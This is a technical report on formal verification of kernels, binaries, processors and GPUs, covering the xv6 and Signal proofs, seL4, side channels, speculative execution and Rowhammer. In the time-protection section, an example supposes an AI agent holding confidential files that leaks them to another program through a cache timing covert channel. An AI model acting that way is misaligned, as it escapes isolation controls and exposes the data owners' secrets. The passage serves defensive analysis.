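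Proofs about machine code need a model of each kind of processor. Slides from Lean (2026) describe Kraken, a Lean model of x64, the instruction set of most desktop computers. The project started after a hackathon in December 2025. Its developers intend it for sequential software that computes with common registers and memory, so it isn't meant for kernels like xv6 that run on several cores.

The same slides describe an obstacle that better AI will not automatically remove. Many verification tools turn a program and its specification into a list of statements to prove, such as "this write falls inside the buffer". Inside a proof assistant, such tools have so far become too slow as programs grow. The proof assistant's kernel has to check every step, so even an agent that found each proof instantly would have to wait for the kernel to finish.

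### Comparing the figures

The xv6 proof has about 240 lines of proof per line of source code (1,597,440 ÷ 6,657). The original seL4 proof has about 24 (200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C), or 20 if seL4 is counted as 10,000 lines of code. This roughly tenfold difference does not show that AI needs ten times as much proof to establish the same thing.

Much of the difference comes from what people count. Without the generated files, the xv6 ratio falls to 190. The total also includes the reusable framework and the proofs about user programs, whose source code is not part of the 6,657 lines. Counting only the lines about the kernel gives a ratio of 109.

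The theorems also differ. The xv6 proof covers eight cores, device activity and power failures, and reasons about each machine instruction, while the original seL4 proof covered one core and stopped at the C code. Human experts prefer to write short commands that make the proof assistant search for the details, whereas agents can write out every detail, which takes more lines but less checking time. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to translate the entire development into Lean, the result was about half as long.

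| | seL4, original proof | xv6 | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10,000 lines of kernel code | A 6,657-line kernel and seven user programs | A small program using libsignal |
| Level of the proof | C, with the binary added later | RISC-V binary | Arm binary |
| Lines of proof | About 200,000 | About 1.6 million | About 6.5 million |
| Work or time | About 20 person-years | 102 days, two people | Four weeks |
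| Cost of AI | None | Under $3,000 in subscriptions | Not disclosed |
| Main omission | Several cores, timing and device access to memory | Liveness and non-interference | Key generation and low-level cryptography |

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, which a team can complete in much less than the twenty years reported by Tom's Hardware. The xv6 work took at most about seven person-months, so seL4 required roughly 35 times as much effort. However, more than 40% of the seL4 effort went into building new tools and frameworks, whereas the xv6 researchers could start from a mature logic and an official description of RISC-V. Without the tools, Heiser's figure for seL4 is 11 person-years, which lowers the ratio to about 20.

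Even with a large allowance for these differences, the xv6 researchers used much less labour than the seL4 team, and they proved more about the hardware than that team originally did. AI has greatly reduced the work of producing the millions of lines that a checker can verify, but the number of lines that people must read and trust has not fallen in the same way. The statement of the xv6 screen theorem depends on about 4,600 lines written for the project and 21,000 lines of the RISC-V description, a total of nearly 26,000, which is almost the same as DeepMind's figure for Signal.

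### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof about a binary is especially easy to break. If a programmer changes one line of source code, the compiler may produce different instructions and move functions to new addresses, and every proof that contains an old address will fail. Few human experts would be willing to repair a million lines of proof after each compilation.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof for 26 new versions of xv6 and measured the work for 25 of them. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, even though a typical update changed about 2,800 lines of specifications and proofs. Together, the 25 updates took 39.5 hours, less than 2% of the agents' total time. On seL4, people usually needed two or three days for a small optimisation.

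The slowest update took 12.2 hours. In that version, the programmers had added a check to the C code, so the specification had to change as well as the addresses. Across the rest of the project, too, changing an existing specification took longer than any other kind of work. Strengthening the guarantee of one system call could require changes in many files, and the agents were better at writing new proofs than at reorganising old ones. None of the 26 updates seems comparable to adding the new kind of capability that took the seL4 team a person-year, so it is still unclear how well agents would handle a major new feature.

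The proof also needs repair when the model of the hardware changes. The agents took 10.9 hours to repair it after the correction to the official RISC-V description, which also brought in unrelated updates. Two smaller changes took 1.7 hours and 0.8 hours. For comparison, checking the finished Rocq proof from the beginning takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. Checking the Lean version is about five times faster.

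Agents can also move proofs between proof assistants. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents ported the verified C compiler CompCert to Lean in six weeks. A port is easier than a new proof because the agents can follow an existing argument, but it frees a project from depending for decades on the tool it started with. Porting can also reveal errors. While porting xv6, an agent discovered that the tool for translating the RISC-V description into Lean evaluated some conditions that it should have skipped.

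The Signal proofs will need the same kind of maintenance, because they apply to one compiled program and a new release of libsignal would change its bytes. DeepMind has published its specifications and proofs, so other people can try to update them. Unless updating them takes little enough work to do for every release, the proofs will soon apply only to an old version of the software.

### Linux, GPU drivers and machine-learning frameworks

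Suppose the money, prompts and labor needed for the xv6 proof grew in proportion to the number of lines. A system of ten million lines, which is smaller than Linux, would need about 1,500 times as much of each. The subscriptions would cost around $4.5 million, which a large technology company could easily afford. But the agents would also need about nine million prompts, and the two researchers' seven person-months would become more than 800 person-years. Reusing the framework would reduce these figures, but they would be far higher under Heiser's rule that effort grows with the square of the specification's size.

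Linux also differs from xv6 in how often it changes and how much hardware it supports. Its developers merge more than a thousand changes in a typical week, and many alter what the system does. It supports thousands of devices, each of which needs a model before anyone can prove its driver correct. The xv6 machine has only a serial port, an interrupt controller and a disk, and tests found errors in the models of all three.

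astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, points to a more basic requirement. Before anyone can verify existing code, they need a formal account of what its language means and tools for proving things about it. Some old languages lack both. Proofs about binaries partly avoid this problem, because one model of the processor works for programs in every language. Both the xv6 and the Signal projects benefited from this.

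AI doesn't help as much with GPUs. A GPU driver communicates with a complicated chip that has its own memory, scheduler and built-in software. Researchers outside the manufacturer usually lack the documents they would need to model the chip accurately. Nvidia, for example, documents an intermediate language for its GPUs in detail but publishes much less about the machine instructions that the chips run. The agents that wrote the Arm model worked from a public description. Without one, they would have to infer the chip's behaviour from experiments, and an attacker might find a case that the experiments missed.

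Machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch are also hard to verify because they combine Python, C++ and GPU code, and can generate new GPU programs while a model is running. Engineers can't verify these programs before they exist, so they would have to verify the generator or make it produce a proof with each new program, as in proof-carrying code. The right numerical answer is also hard to specify, since the result may depend on the order in which the GPU adds numbers. For many security purposes, a narrower specification would be enough, such as one requiring that a GPU program never access another customer's memory, whatever numbers it computes.

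For these systems, confining the old code may be more sensible than verifying all of it. The fall in costs helps because engineers can now verify a larger core, perhaps one that includes a file system or a cryptographic library. astrangeattractor adds that people might not adopt verified code even if it existed, so a core that works underneath existing software has a practical advantage.

### A result that would settle the question

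A good test would be to verify a widely used component of about 100,000 lines that nobody designed for verification, such as the parts of Linux that manage memory and isolate virtual machines. This is 15 times the size of xv6. If labour grows in proportion to size, a comparable project would take about eight person-years, and if it grows with the square of size, about 125. These estimates are far enough apart that one well-documented project could show which is closer, although reusable tools would make the result somewhat harder to interpret.

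The proof would have to cover several cores and include non-interference, since isolation between customers is one of the main reasons to verify such a system. The team should publish its working hours and full computing costs, and outside experts should review the specification. The team should then keep the proof up to date with the public version of the software for at least a year. Success would be strong evidence that AI can make proofs cheap enough for most of the software on a powerful machine. If the labour grew much faster than the code, or if the proof fell behind the software after a few months, the case for verifying only small components would be much stronger.

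## Verifying processor and accelerator designs

The seL4, xv6 and Signal proofs all assume that the processor follows its instruction set architecture (ISA). To prove this, engineers must show that the chip's register-transfer level (RTL) design refines the ISA. Chip companies routinely prove blocks of a chip correct, but no company has published a proof that a whole modern server processor implements its ISA.

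The main obstacle is *state explosion*, in which each extra bit of storage doubles the number of possible states. Even a small 32-bit RISC-V core has 31 general registers and a program counter, which together hold 1,024 bits and so have $2^{1024}$ possible states, a number with 309 digits. This leaves out the pipeline, the caches and the memory. Model checkers can describe large sets of states with formulas instead of listing them, but a whole processor is usually still too large.

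### How chip companies check their designs

Companies avoid much of this explosion by comparing a circuit's RTL with the logic gates that software generates from it. An *equivalence checker* pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the gates, so it only has to compare the logic that computes each register's next value. Suppose the RTL computes "(a and b) or (a and c)", and the software has replaced this with "a and (b or c)" to save a gate. A SAT solver searches for values of a, b and c that make the two differ, and finds none. If every pair of registers agrees, two circuits that start in the same state will always behave alike. But a mistake in the RTL will also be in the gates, so this check cannot show that the RTL follows the ISA.

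Engineers use model checking to verify control logic one block at a time. They might prove that two units never use the same bus at once.

Arithmetic needs a different method. A double-precision divider takes two 64-bit numbers, and testing every pair at a billion per second would take about $10^{22}$ years. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to a few divisions. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, it returned about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel set aside $475 million to cover the cost of the flaw.

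The Pentium worked out a quotient two bits at a time. Let *d* be the divisor and $r_0$ the number to divide, scaled so that it is no larger than $2d/3$. At step *j*, the circuit looked up a digit $q_j$ between −2 and 2 in a table and computed

$r_j = 4r_{j-1} - q_j d$.

The invariant is that $|r_j| \le 2d/3$ after every step. While it holds, the first *n* digits give the quotient with an error of at most $\frac{2}{3} \cdot 4^{-n}$. Five entries in the table contained 0 where they should have contained 2. When the divider used one of these entries, $4r_{j-1}$ could be close to $8d/3$, so subtracting nothing left a remainder about four times the permitted size, and later digits could not correct the error. To prove the divider correct, engineers check that every table entry preserves the invariant, and this check would have failed at the five bad entries. If every entry passes, the invariant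 holds for all pairs of inputs by induction.

After 1994, chip companies invested heavily in such proofs. AMD used a theorem prover called ACL2 to check the division routine of its K5 processor and then the main floating-point operations of the Athlon. Intel's engineers reported in 2009 that formal verification had become their main check on the Core i7's execution cluster, which carries out the small internal operations that make up each instruction. They stopped writing coverage-driven tests for that cluster. The work took about 20 person-years, roughly as much as the original seL4 proof, and covered one part of one chip. Tools have since improved. By 2023, a commercial tool could prove a double-precision divider correct in seven and a half hours, once engineers had divided the problem into parts.

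Companies still rely on simulation to verify the whole chip. They run long streams of random and hand-written programs on the simulated RTL and compare the results with those of a reference model. This tests all the parts together, but only on the programs they run.

### Arm's checks on whole pipelines

Many of the worst processor bugs come from interactions between instructions. A processor works on several instructions at once, so one may need a result that an earlier one has computed but not yet stored. *Forwarding* circuits pass the result directly to the instruction that needs it. In a pre-release Arm design, these circuits could pick up the wrong value if the processor had just skipped a conditional instruction. The shortest program that triggered the bug needed five instructions of particular kinds, lined up with one of the chip's two pipelines. A tester would have needed detailed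 knowledge of that chip to write such a program.

*End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the method that caught it. A model checker starts with an empty pipeline, tries every short sequence of instructions, and checks whether the last instruction changes the registers as the ISA requires. Arm's engineers automatically translated the company's reference manuals into Verilog, including 1,280 instruction encodings for its larger processors. They split the verification into thousands of small checks that ran in parallel. By 2016 they had applied the method to eight processors, from simple microcontrollers to 64-bit designs that execute instructions out of order. They found bugs in all eight that would have been hard to find by simulation.

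These checks rule out bugs only in sequences up to a chosen length. Arm still had to verify exceptions, instruction fetching and memory management. The memory management circuit is especially important for security because it enforces the tables that seL4 and AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine use to keep programs apart.

A theorem prover can cover sequences of any length, but Reid and colleagues preferred automatic tools because companies cannot hire enough experts in theorem proving. That was a strong reason in 2016, but it is weaker now that AI agents can write most of a proof.

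### Formal descriptions of instruction sets

Proving that a chip follows its ISA requires a specification of the ISA in a formal language. English manuals are easy to misread. For example, one RISC-V jump instruction adds an offset to a register and then clears the lowest bit of the sum. If the register holds 7 and the offset is 1, the program continues at address 8. If a designer misread the manual and cleared the register's lowest bit before adding, the program would continue at address 7.

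Sail is a language for writing such descriptions precisely. RISC-V's governing body adopted a Sail description as an official reference model in 2020 (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*), and people who propose new instructions now normally have to add them to it. Tools can turn a Sail description into an emulator for tests or, as in the xv6 proof, into definitions for one of several proof assistants.

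Ideally, people who verify software and people who verify chips use the same description of the instruction set. Otherwise, a program may depend on behaviour that the chip doesn't provide. In *Flexible Instruction-Set Semantics via Type Classes* (2021), Bourgeat, Clester and colleagues warned that descriptions in specialised languages like Sail are hard to share, because every pairing of a language with a proof tool needs its own translator, so five languages and six tools would need 30. They also found Sail's output for Coq (now Rocq) too verbose to work with, so they described RISC-V in Haskell, a general-purpose language that already had translators. The verbosity seems to matter less now, since agents managed to use the Sail description for xv6. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) offers another description meant to serve both compiler and processor proofs.

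AI can produce formal descriptions of simple instruction sets quickly. Fang and Xiong (2026) report in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* that an agent took 30 minutes to build an interpreter for 47 basic RISC-V instructions, with 1,859 lines of verified Rocq. However, the agent also derived the specification from the English requirements, so if it misread them, the same mistake could appear in both the specification and the program. The interpreter is software that imitates a processor, so this result doesn't show whether agents can verify a circuit.

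### Processors proved against their instruction sets

Ploix and colleagues verified CHERIoT-Ibex, an open-source Microsoft processor for small devices. It replaces ordinary pointers with hardware *capabilities*, which combine an address with the range of memory a program may use and the operations it may perform there. If the faulty buffer program received a capability for its 64 bytes, the processor would block the write four billion bytes away. A program can derive a new capability only by narrowing an old one, so it cannot give itself more access.

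To save space, the processor stores each range in a compressed form. A range of up to 511 bytes can start and end anywhere, but a range of 1,000 bytes must start and end at even addresses. The designers therefore had to add many checks for ranges that the format cannot represent exactly, and they could easily make mistakes in these checks. Verification exposed about 30 bugs, mostly in the capability features. Four let a program gain access it should not have had.

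The main result is that the processor makes exactly the sequence of memory accesses that the Sail description requires, if both start in the same state. The researchers proved this for runs of any length with a method called *k-induction*. The tool checks whether a property that has held for *k* consecutive clock cycles must also hold in the next. This check often fails because the tool considers a starting state that the processor can never reach. The researchers studied each such failure, found an invariant that excluded the state, and tried again. This work is slow for people, but it resembles the cycle of failure and repair that agents handle well in software proofs.

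CHERIoT-Ibex has a three-stage pipeline and no cache, branch predictor or virtual memory. Server processors have all three, and they run instructions out of order on many cores.

Lee and Kang (2026) addressed the last two features in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA*. Suppose *x* and *y* are both initially 0, and one core writes 1 to *x* and then to *y* while another reads *y* and then *x*. The second core can carry out its read of *x* early and so see the new *y* but the old *x*, which RISC-V permits. But if both reads use the same address, RISC-V forbids the first from returning a newer value than the second. A core that reads early must therefore detect the conflict, discard the result and read again.

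Reasoning about reordering inside each core and interference between cores at the same time would be very hard. Lee and Kang separated the two problems with a simple core that executes one instruction at a time, in order. They proved that

$\text{Core} \sqsubseteq \text{SimpleCore}$

and

$n \cdot \text{SimpleCore} + \text{Memory} \sqsubseteq \text{ISA}$,

where $\sqsubseteq$ means "refines". Together, these results show that *n* real cores connected to the same memory also refine the ISA. The theorem covers every program, any number of cores and any buffer size. It is the first such proof about an out-of-order multiprocessor that tools can turn into RTL.

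AI agents wrote most of the proofs, while the researchers designed the original specifications and invariants. One agent found that a specification omitted a possible state of a memory read, and proposed the right correction. When an agent added instructions that read and write memory in one step, it wrongly modelled each write as taking effect after all the core's earlier writes. The real design could make the write visible sooner, and the researchers had to suggest a better rule.

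The proof assumes an idealised memory, so it does not cover caches. The core also lacks features that make commercial processors fast, such as starting several instructions in one cycle. It cannot read or write single bytes, so it could not run xv6. The researchers expect to add caches by reusing existing proofs. That seems realistic, because each refinement can stay in place when somebody replaces the component beneath it.

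Lee and Kang wrote their core in a language from which they could generate both a circuit and a Rocq model. Most companies instead have large amounts of existing Verilog, and Hickey found no general tool for bringing Verilog into Lean. *Rtl2lean* (2026) now describes one, which also uses language models to propose intermediate lemmas. *CircuitProver* (2026) addresses the related problem of reusing circuit proofs in Lean. Such tools could let agents work on commercial designs, although people would have to trust the translation.

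### One theorem from application to processor

Engineers can verify a compiler and a processor separately and still build a faulty system if the two proofs make different assumptions. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021), in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, avoided this by proving a single theorem in Coq about an entire small computer that switches a light bulb on or off in response to network packets. The theorem covers the application, the device drivers, the compiler and a RISC-V processor with a four-stage pipeline.

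*The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter, 2020) describes how the team replaced conventional hardware and software with verified pieces and showed that each piece worked with its mainstream counterpart. MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Hardware* describes the final theorem as covering "everything digital".

A joined theorem also reduces what people have to trust. The lightbulb theorem covers the system's inputs and outputs and does not refer to the instruction set. If the instruction set description contained a mistake, the proofs would succeed only if the compiler and the processor both followed the mistaken version, and the bulb would still work correctly. A mistake in the RISC-V description could, however, undermine the xv6 theorem. A proof that a processor refines that description would remove the need to trust the description, but people would then have to trust a model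 of the circuit language.

The demonstration covered only a single-purpose device with one application, a simple compiler and one processor core. Even so, Erbsen describes the wider research as a "several-year, several-person" effort in *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*. That research also produced a server that authenticates its users with public-key cryptography. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024) present the server as a test of how many layers one proof can cover with different tools in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*. Agents have since reduced the labour needed for kernel and processor proofs, so a team could now reasonably try to join proofs about much larger systems.

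### What outsiders can prove about AI accelerators

To prove that a GPU implements its instruction set, researchers would need its RTL and a full description of its machine instructions, and Nvidia publishes neither. Nvidia does document PTX, an intermediate language shared by different generations of its GPUs, which its software translates into the chip's own instructions, known as SASS. AMD publishes manuals for its GPUs' machine instructions, which would give researchers a better start, but they would still have to turn those manuals into a formal description and obtain the RTL.

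Researchers have tried to fill some of the gaps with experiments. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) models three generations of Nvidia's tensor cores, the units that multiply small matrices. *SFU-Sim* (2026) reproduces, bit for bit, the instructions that compute functions such as reciprocals and square roots. An instruction with one 32-bit input has only about 4.3 billion cases, so a researcher can compare a model with the chip on every one. Matrix instructions can have too many cases to test this way. One common instruction multiplies a 16-by-16 matrix by a 16-by-8 matrix, and their 16-bit entries add up to 6,144 bits of input.

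Researchers can already prove properties of GPU programs at the level of PTX. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) presents a model that at first lets every memory read return any value, then discards each combination of values that the PTX memory rules forbid. Suppose one thread writes 1 to *x*, then it and a second thread wait for each other at a barrier, and then the second thread reads *x*. The read could at first return any value, but the rules leave only 1. A program is correct if every remaining combination gives the right answer.

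With help from AI, they verified seven kinds of program, including simplified versions of the calculations inside a language model.

| GPU program | PTX instructions | Lines of proof | Lines per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add for each item in a list | 18 | 1,077 | 60 |
| Matrix multiplication, one thread per result | 42 | 1,923 | 46 |
| Matrix multiplication on 2020-generation tensor cores | 94 | 5,418 | 58 |
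| Matrix multiplication on 2022-generation tensor cores | 98 | 16,973 | 173 |
| Attention | 67 | 2,045 | 31 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer | 120 | 5,722 | 48 |
| Two threads sharing out work | 15 | 876 | 58 |

The two tensor-core programs are almost the same length, but the newer one needed three times as much proof. It copies data and multiplies matrices in the background while the threads continue, so the proof must show that each result is ready before a thread uses it. If newer chips use more such features, proofs may become harder even if programs stay short. The researchers also wrote these programs by hand to keep them simple, and they expect optimised compiler output to be harder to verify.

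The proofs assume that Nvidia's translator and the chip both implement PTX correctly, and that the program never does anything PTX leaves undefined. A GPU driver may translate PTX again when the program runs, so the machine code may not exist when the researchers finish their proof. Verifying the machine code, SASS, would avoid both the translator and some ambiguities in PTX. For example, a program may read a number, multiply it by zero and store the result. The stored value appears to depend on the read but is always zero, so the translator may reorder the read and the store. Koska and colleagues left out a PTX rule that relies on such dependencies. Their model therefore allows more behaviour than PTX does, which makes proofs harder but doesn't make them unsound.

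They also treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. This makes sums independent of the order of addition, but it also hides rounding errors, so a program could satisfy its theorem and still compute badly inaccurate results. The gap is serious for proofs about a model's answers, but not for proofs of isolation between customers.

Links between chips are another gap. The largest AI models run on many GPUs at once, but the PTX model covers programs that run one after another on a single GPU. Extending it to multiple GPUs would require rules for when and in what order data sent over a link becomes visible on the other chip.

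Faulty firmware could leave a GPU insecure even if the rest of the chip is proven correct, because firmware starts the GPU and sets up its protections. Nvidia has described using SPARK, a language with built-in proof tools, for some of its security-critical firmware. Programmers often use SPARK to prove that code has no run-time errors such as buffer overflows, which is useful but much weaker than proving that the firmware enforces the right policy. No published proof covers all the firmware of a current AI accelerator.

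### Results that would change the picture

The next step for processors would be to verify an open-source RISC-V design that can run Linux on several cores, including its caches and virtual memory, against the official Sail description. The proof should cover runs of any length, and the team should record how much labour it took. The proof could then be combined with one about an operating system like xv6. A commercial processor takes two years or more to develop, and its RTL keeps changing for much of that time. To verify one, agents would have to update the proof as the RTL changes and finish it before the processor is manufactured.

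For accelerators, the decisive result depends more on manufacturers' cooperation than on proof technology. A company would have to give outside reviewers its machine instruction set, its RTL and a proof that the RTL correctly implements the instruction set. It could begin by proving a smaller theorem that is more useful for security, namely that every memory access from any part of the chip passes through the address checks and that only authorised firmware can change the rules for those checks. This proof would not require a model of floating-point arithmetic or of most instructions, but it would still require the RTL. Even a very capable proof-writing AI could not prove the theorem unless the manufacturer provided it.

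## Physical effects that hardware models leave out

A processor can follow its instruction set perfectly and still leak a secret or lose a stored bit. The proofs described so far model instructions as producing values and wires as carrying ones and zeros. Real chips also take time, draw power and store bits as small electric charges that drain away. Attackers have exploited all three effects, so the usefulness of a hardware proof depends on how well its model captures them.

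### Timing

Suppose a server compares a caller's guess with a 16-byte secret. The specification requires the answer "yes" if all the bytes match and "no" otherwise. The program compares one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. It is easy to prove that this program meets the specification.

A caller who sees only the answers might need $256^{16}$ guesses, a number with 39 digits. A caller who can also measure the server's response time can find the bytes one by one. If the first byte is wrong, the program stops after one comparison, and if it is right, the program makes at least two. The caller tries up to 256 values for the first byte, keeps the one that takes longest, and moves on to the second. The whole search takes at most

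$16 \times 256 = 4{,}096$

tries, though on a noisy network the caller has to repeat each one and average the times. The proof is still valid, because the program answers every guess correctly. But the specification covered only the answer, and the caller could observe more than that.

The usual fix is to compare all 16 bytes every time and return the result only at the end. More generally, *constant-time* programs keep secrets out of branch conditions, memory addresses and the inputs of any instruction whose duration varies. Programmers can't tell from an ordinary instruction set which instructions vary in duration. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) points out that the verified cryptographic library HACL\* assumes multiplication takes constant time, which is false on some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors.

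A *leakage contract* fills this gap. As *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) explains, it specifies at the level of the instruction set what a program may reveal through side channels. For a program with public data *p* and secret *s*, let *L*(*p*, *s*) be the list of items that the contract treats as leaked, such as branch conditions and addresses. Let *T*(*p*, *s*) be what an attacker observes in each clock cycle. The chip satisfies the contract if, for every *p*,

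$L(p,s_1)=L(p,s_2)$ for all $s_1,s_2$ implies $T(p,s_1)=T(p,s_2)$ for all $s_1,s_2$.

Programmers then only have to show that *L* doesn't depend on the secret. The program that stops early fails this test because its branches depend on how many bytes of the guess are right.

Lau and colleagues proved in Rocq that a four-stage RISC processor with branch prediction and interrupts satisfies such a contract. An instruction set usually leaves open when the processor responds to an interrupt, so a processor could implement it correctly and still let that timing depend on a secret. Their specification requires the timing to depend only on public information.

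The proof also exposed a mistake in their contract. One instruction sets the address the processor jumps to on an interrupt, and the contract has to treat that address as leaked because it affects what the processor does next. An earlier project that verified constant-time software had missed this. Lau and colleagues then combined the processor proof with an analysis of a compiled encryption program, Salsa20, to prove in one theorem that the program's secrets cannot affect the processor's timing in any clock cycle. People no longer need to trust the contract for that program, but they still have to trust a model of memory.

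This theorem covers timing channels that nobody has discovered yet, as long as they arise in the circuit's RTL design. However, it only covers differences in the number of clock cycles, and an attacker measures time in seconds. In 2022 researchers described Hertzbleed, an attack that exploits how Intel and AMD processors adjust their clock speed to their power use. Power use depends on the data, so a constant-time program could take the same number of cycles for two keys but a different number of seconds. The researchers used this difference to recover keys from a remote server. A fixed clock speed would prevent the attack but make the processor slower. Lau and colleagues exclude power use and timing within a cycle from their proof.

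### Speculative execution

A processor often reaches a branch before it has the data to decide which way to go. It guesses, carries on, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. Registers and memory then hold the values the instruction set requires, but the cache may still contain data that the processor fetched after the wrong guess. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, disclosed in January 2018, recover secrets from such traces.

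A version of the repaired buffer program might read a byte and use it to choose an entry in a table. After many valid requests, the processor predicts that the bounds check will pass. If an attacker then asks for a byte outside the buffer, the processor may read it and fetch the matching table entry before finishing the check. It discards both results, but the attacker can work out the byte by measuring which table entry now loads quickly. The proof that the program never reads outside its buffer still holds for the instruction set model, but it doesn't protect the byte because that model leaves out the effect of discarded reads on later load times.

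Meltdown affected operating systems more directly. Some processors let a program's speculative instructions use data from kernel memory before checking whether the program had permission to read it. This undermined the isolation that seL4 and other kernels rely on page tables to provide.

Researchers continue to find variants. VMScape (2025) let a virtual machine on AMD's Zen processors or an older Intel generation read memory belonging to the software that managed it. Some Apple processors treat some values in memory as addresses and fetch the data stored at them, which can leak secrets that a program never used as addresses. *InSpectre* (2019) shows that programs that are constant-time at the instruction-set level can leak information through out-of-order execution even without speculation.

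Model checkers can look for all such leaks at once by running two copies of a processor on the same program with different secrets and checking whether the timing ever differs. One common requirement, the *sandboxing contract*, is that speculation must not leak a secret that the program never loads when its instructions run in order.

*RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) applied this test to BOOM, an open-source out-of-order RISC-V processor. It found leaks that began with misaligned addresses, illegal memory accesses and wrongly predicted branches. An earlier tool had found only the branch attacks because its users had to name the source of speculation in advance. This is good evidence that a general requirement can expose attacks that no one has listed.

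Proving that no leaks remain is much harder. In the same experiments, the researchers could prove the contract only for a simple in-order core and a small out-of-order core that supports four instructions. Verification time for the out-of-order core grew exponentially with the size of the reorder buffer, which tracks unfinished instructions. The buffer in that core had four entries, while those in realistic processors usually have more than 100.

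In *Interplay of Efficient Model Checking and Secure Processor Design*, Dong, Wang and colleagues avoided much of this growth. They found that most of the model checker's work went into facts about whether the processor computed correctly, many of which had no bearing on leaks. So they replaced large modules with abstract ones whose outputs could be any fixed function of their past inputs. This guarantees only that two copies of a module with the same past inputs give the same output, which is often enough to show that a secret has no effect. Separate proofs confirm that the real modules fit these abstractions.

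They also redesigned the defences to be easier to verify. The simpler defence holds back all speculatively loaded data until the load is final. A more efficient one withholds the data only from instructions that could leak it, but verifying it requires tracking secrets through the whole processor.

| Processor | What the proof covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four-instruction out-of-order core with a defence | Sandboxing contract | Proved in about two and a half hours |
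| Four-stage pipelined core | Correct behaviour and constant-time contract | Proved in Rocq, with a trusted memory model |
| MegaBOOM, the largest BOOM design | Programs restricted to "safe" instructions do not leak register contents | Proved in about 15 minutes |
| MegaBOOM with the simpler defence | Sandboxing contract | Proved in 2 hours 51 minutes |
| TinyBOOM, a reduced version with the efficient defence | Sandboxing contract | Proved in 12.5 hours, with extra assumptions added by hand |

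MegaBOOM is large for this field, but it is a research processor and the proofs cover only one core. The proofs allow any data to arrive from memory, so they do not verify the memory system. Dong and colleagues report that proof time still grows exponentially with the size of the core. Lee and Kang proved an out-of-order multiprocessor correct for any number of cores, but their theorem does not rule out leaks through timing. Nobody has yet combined a proof of correctness with a proof about leakage for an out-of-order multiprocessor.

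### Time protection in seL4

A leakage contract protects programs that handle their secrets carefully, but it does not stop a hostile program from leaking on purpose. Suppose an AI agent has access to confidential files, and seL4 prevents it from sending messages to another program on the same core. The other program can fill the cache with its own data and wait for its next turn. If the agent uses enough memory in between, it displaces that data, and the other program's next reads are slow. The agent can therefore signal a 1 by using memory and a 0 by staying idle.

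The proof of confidentiality for seL4 doesn't rule this out because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, it has no concept of time. *Time Protection* (2018) proposed that operating systems should isolate programs in time as they already do in memory. They can do so in three steps:

- They give programs separate parts of the larger caches.
- They reset everything inside the core, including small caches and branch predictors, when switching between programs.
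- They wait until a fixed time before starting the next program, because the duration of the reset could itself reveal what the last one did.

The mainstream x86 and Arm processors that researchers tested had no instruction to reset some of this state, so no operating system could close every channel on them. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) describes a new RISC-V instruction, `fence.t`, which resets the core and then waits. It added only 0.4% to the silicon area and no delay beyond the time needed to clear the first-level data cache. *fence.t.s* (2024) applies the idea to OpenC910, an industrial out-of-order core.

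Buckley and colleagues calculate a set of addresses that each program, or the kernel acting on its behalf, might access, so the proof doesn't need an exact model of the cache. If this set stays within the program's own partition, the order of accesses doesn't matter. Ammann recommends this kind of sound overapproximation. It works here because of the hardware's guarantee that one partition cannot affect another, which the manufacturer still has to establish for its chip.

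The seL4 proof remains unfinished. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reports that the original plan to record touched addresses in the kernel's specification broke too many existing proofs, with more than 685 breakages remaining after the team had fixed others. The seL4 work requires both routine repairs and reorganising old proofs. In the xv6 project, AI agents handled many routine repairs but were less good at reorganising old proofs.

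The first planned theorem also covers only programs that never communicate, on a single core without hyperthreading (which runs two programs on one core at once). On a server with many cores, programs could still signal to one another by competing for access to memory. The hardware requirements look more achievable, as *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that an open RISC-V platform called Cheshire now provides all the features that earlier processors lacked.

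### Memory that changes without a write

Every software proof in this report assumes that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it. Rowhammer attacks break this assumption. Main memory stores bits as charges in rows of cells, and repeatedly opening one row can drain charge from neighbouring rows until a bit flips. If the bit belongs to a page table, a program may gain access to another program's memory even though the kernel never granted that access.

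Researchers first demonstrated Rowhammer on ordinary memory more than a decade ago. *GPUHammer* (2025) extended it to GPUs, flipping eight bits on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card, but none on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) then used flips in a GPU's page tables to take control of the computer's main processor. This worked even with an IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. The researchers attribute this to the trust that GPU drivers place in the GPU, so a verified driver that treated everything from the GPU as untrusted could help.

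Nvidia recommended error-correcting memory as the main defence against attacks that flip bits in memory. On these cards, each 16 bytes of data appear to have one byte of check bits, which can correct one flipped bit and detect two. With three flips, the circuit may "correct" the wrong bit and pass on corrupted data without reporting an error. Error correction was adequate while attacks caused few flips, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused far more in *GPUThor*.

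| Attack | GPU | Flipped bits per gigabyte, without error correction |
|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | A6000 | 16 |
| Lin and colleagues | A6000 | 114,488 |
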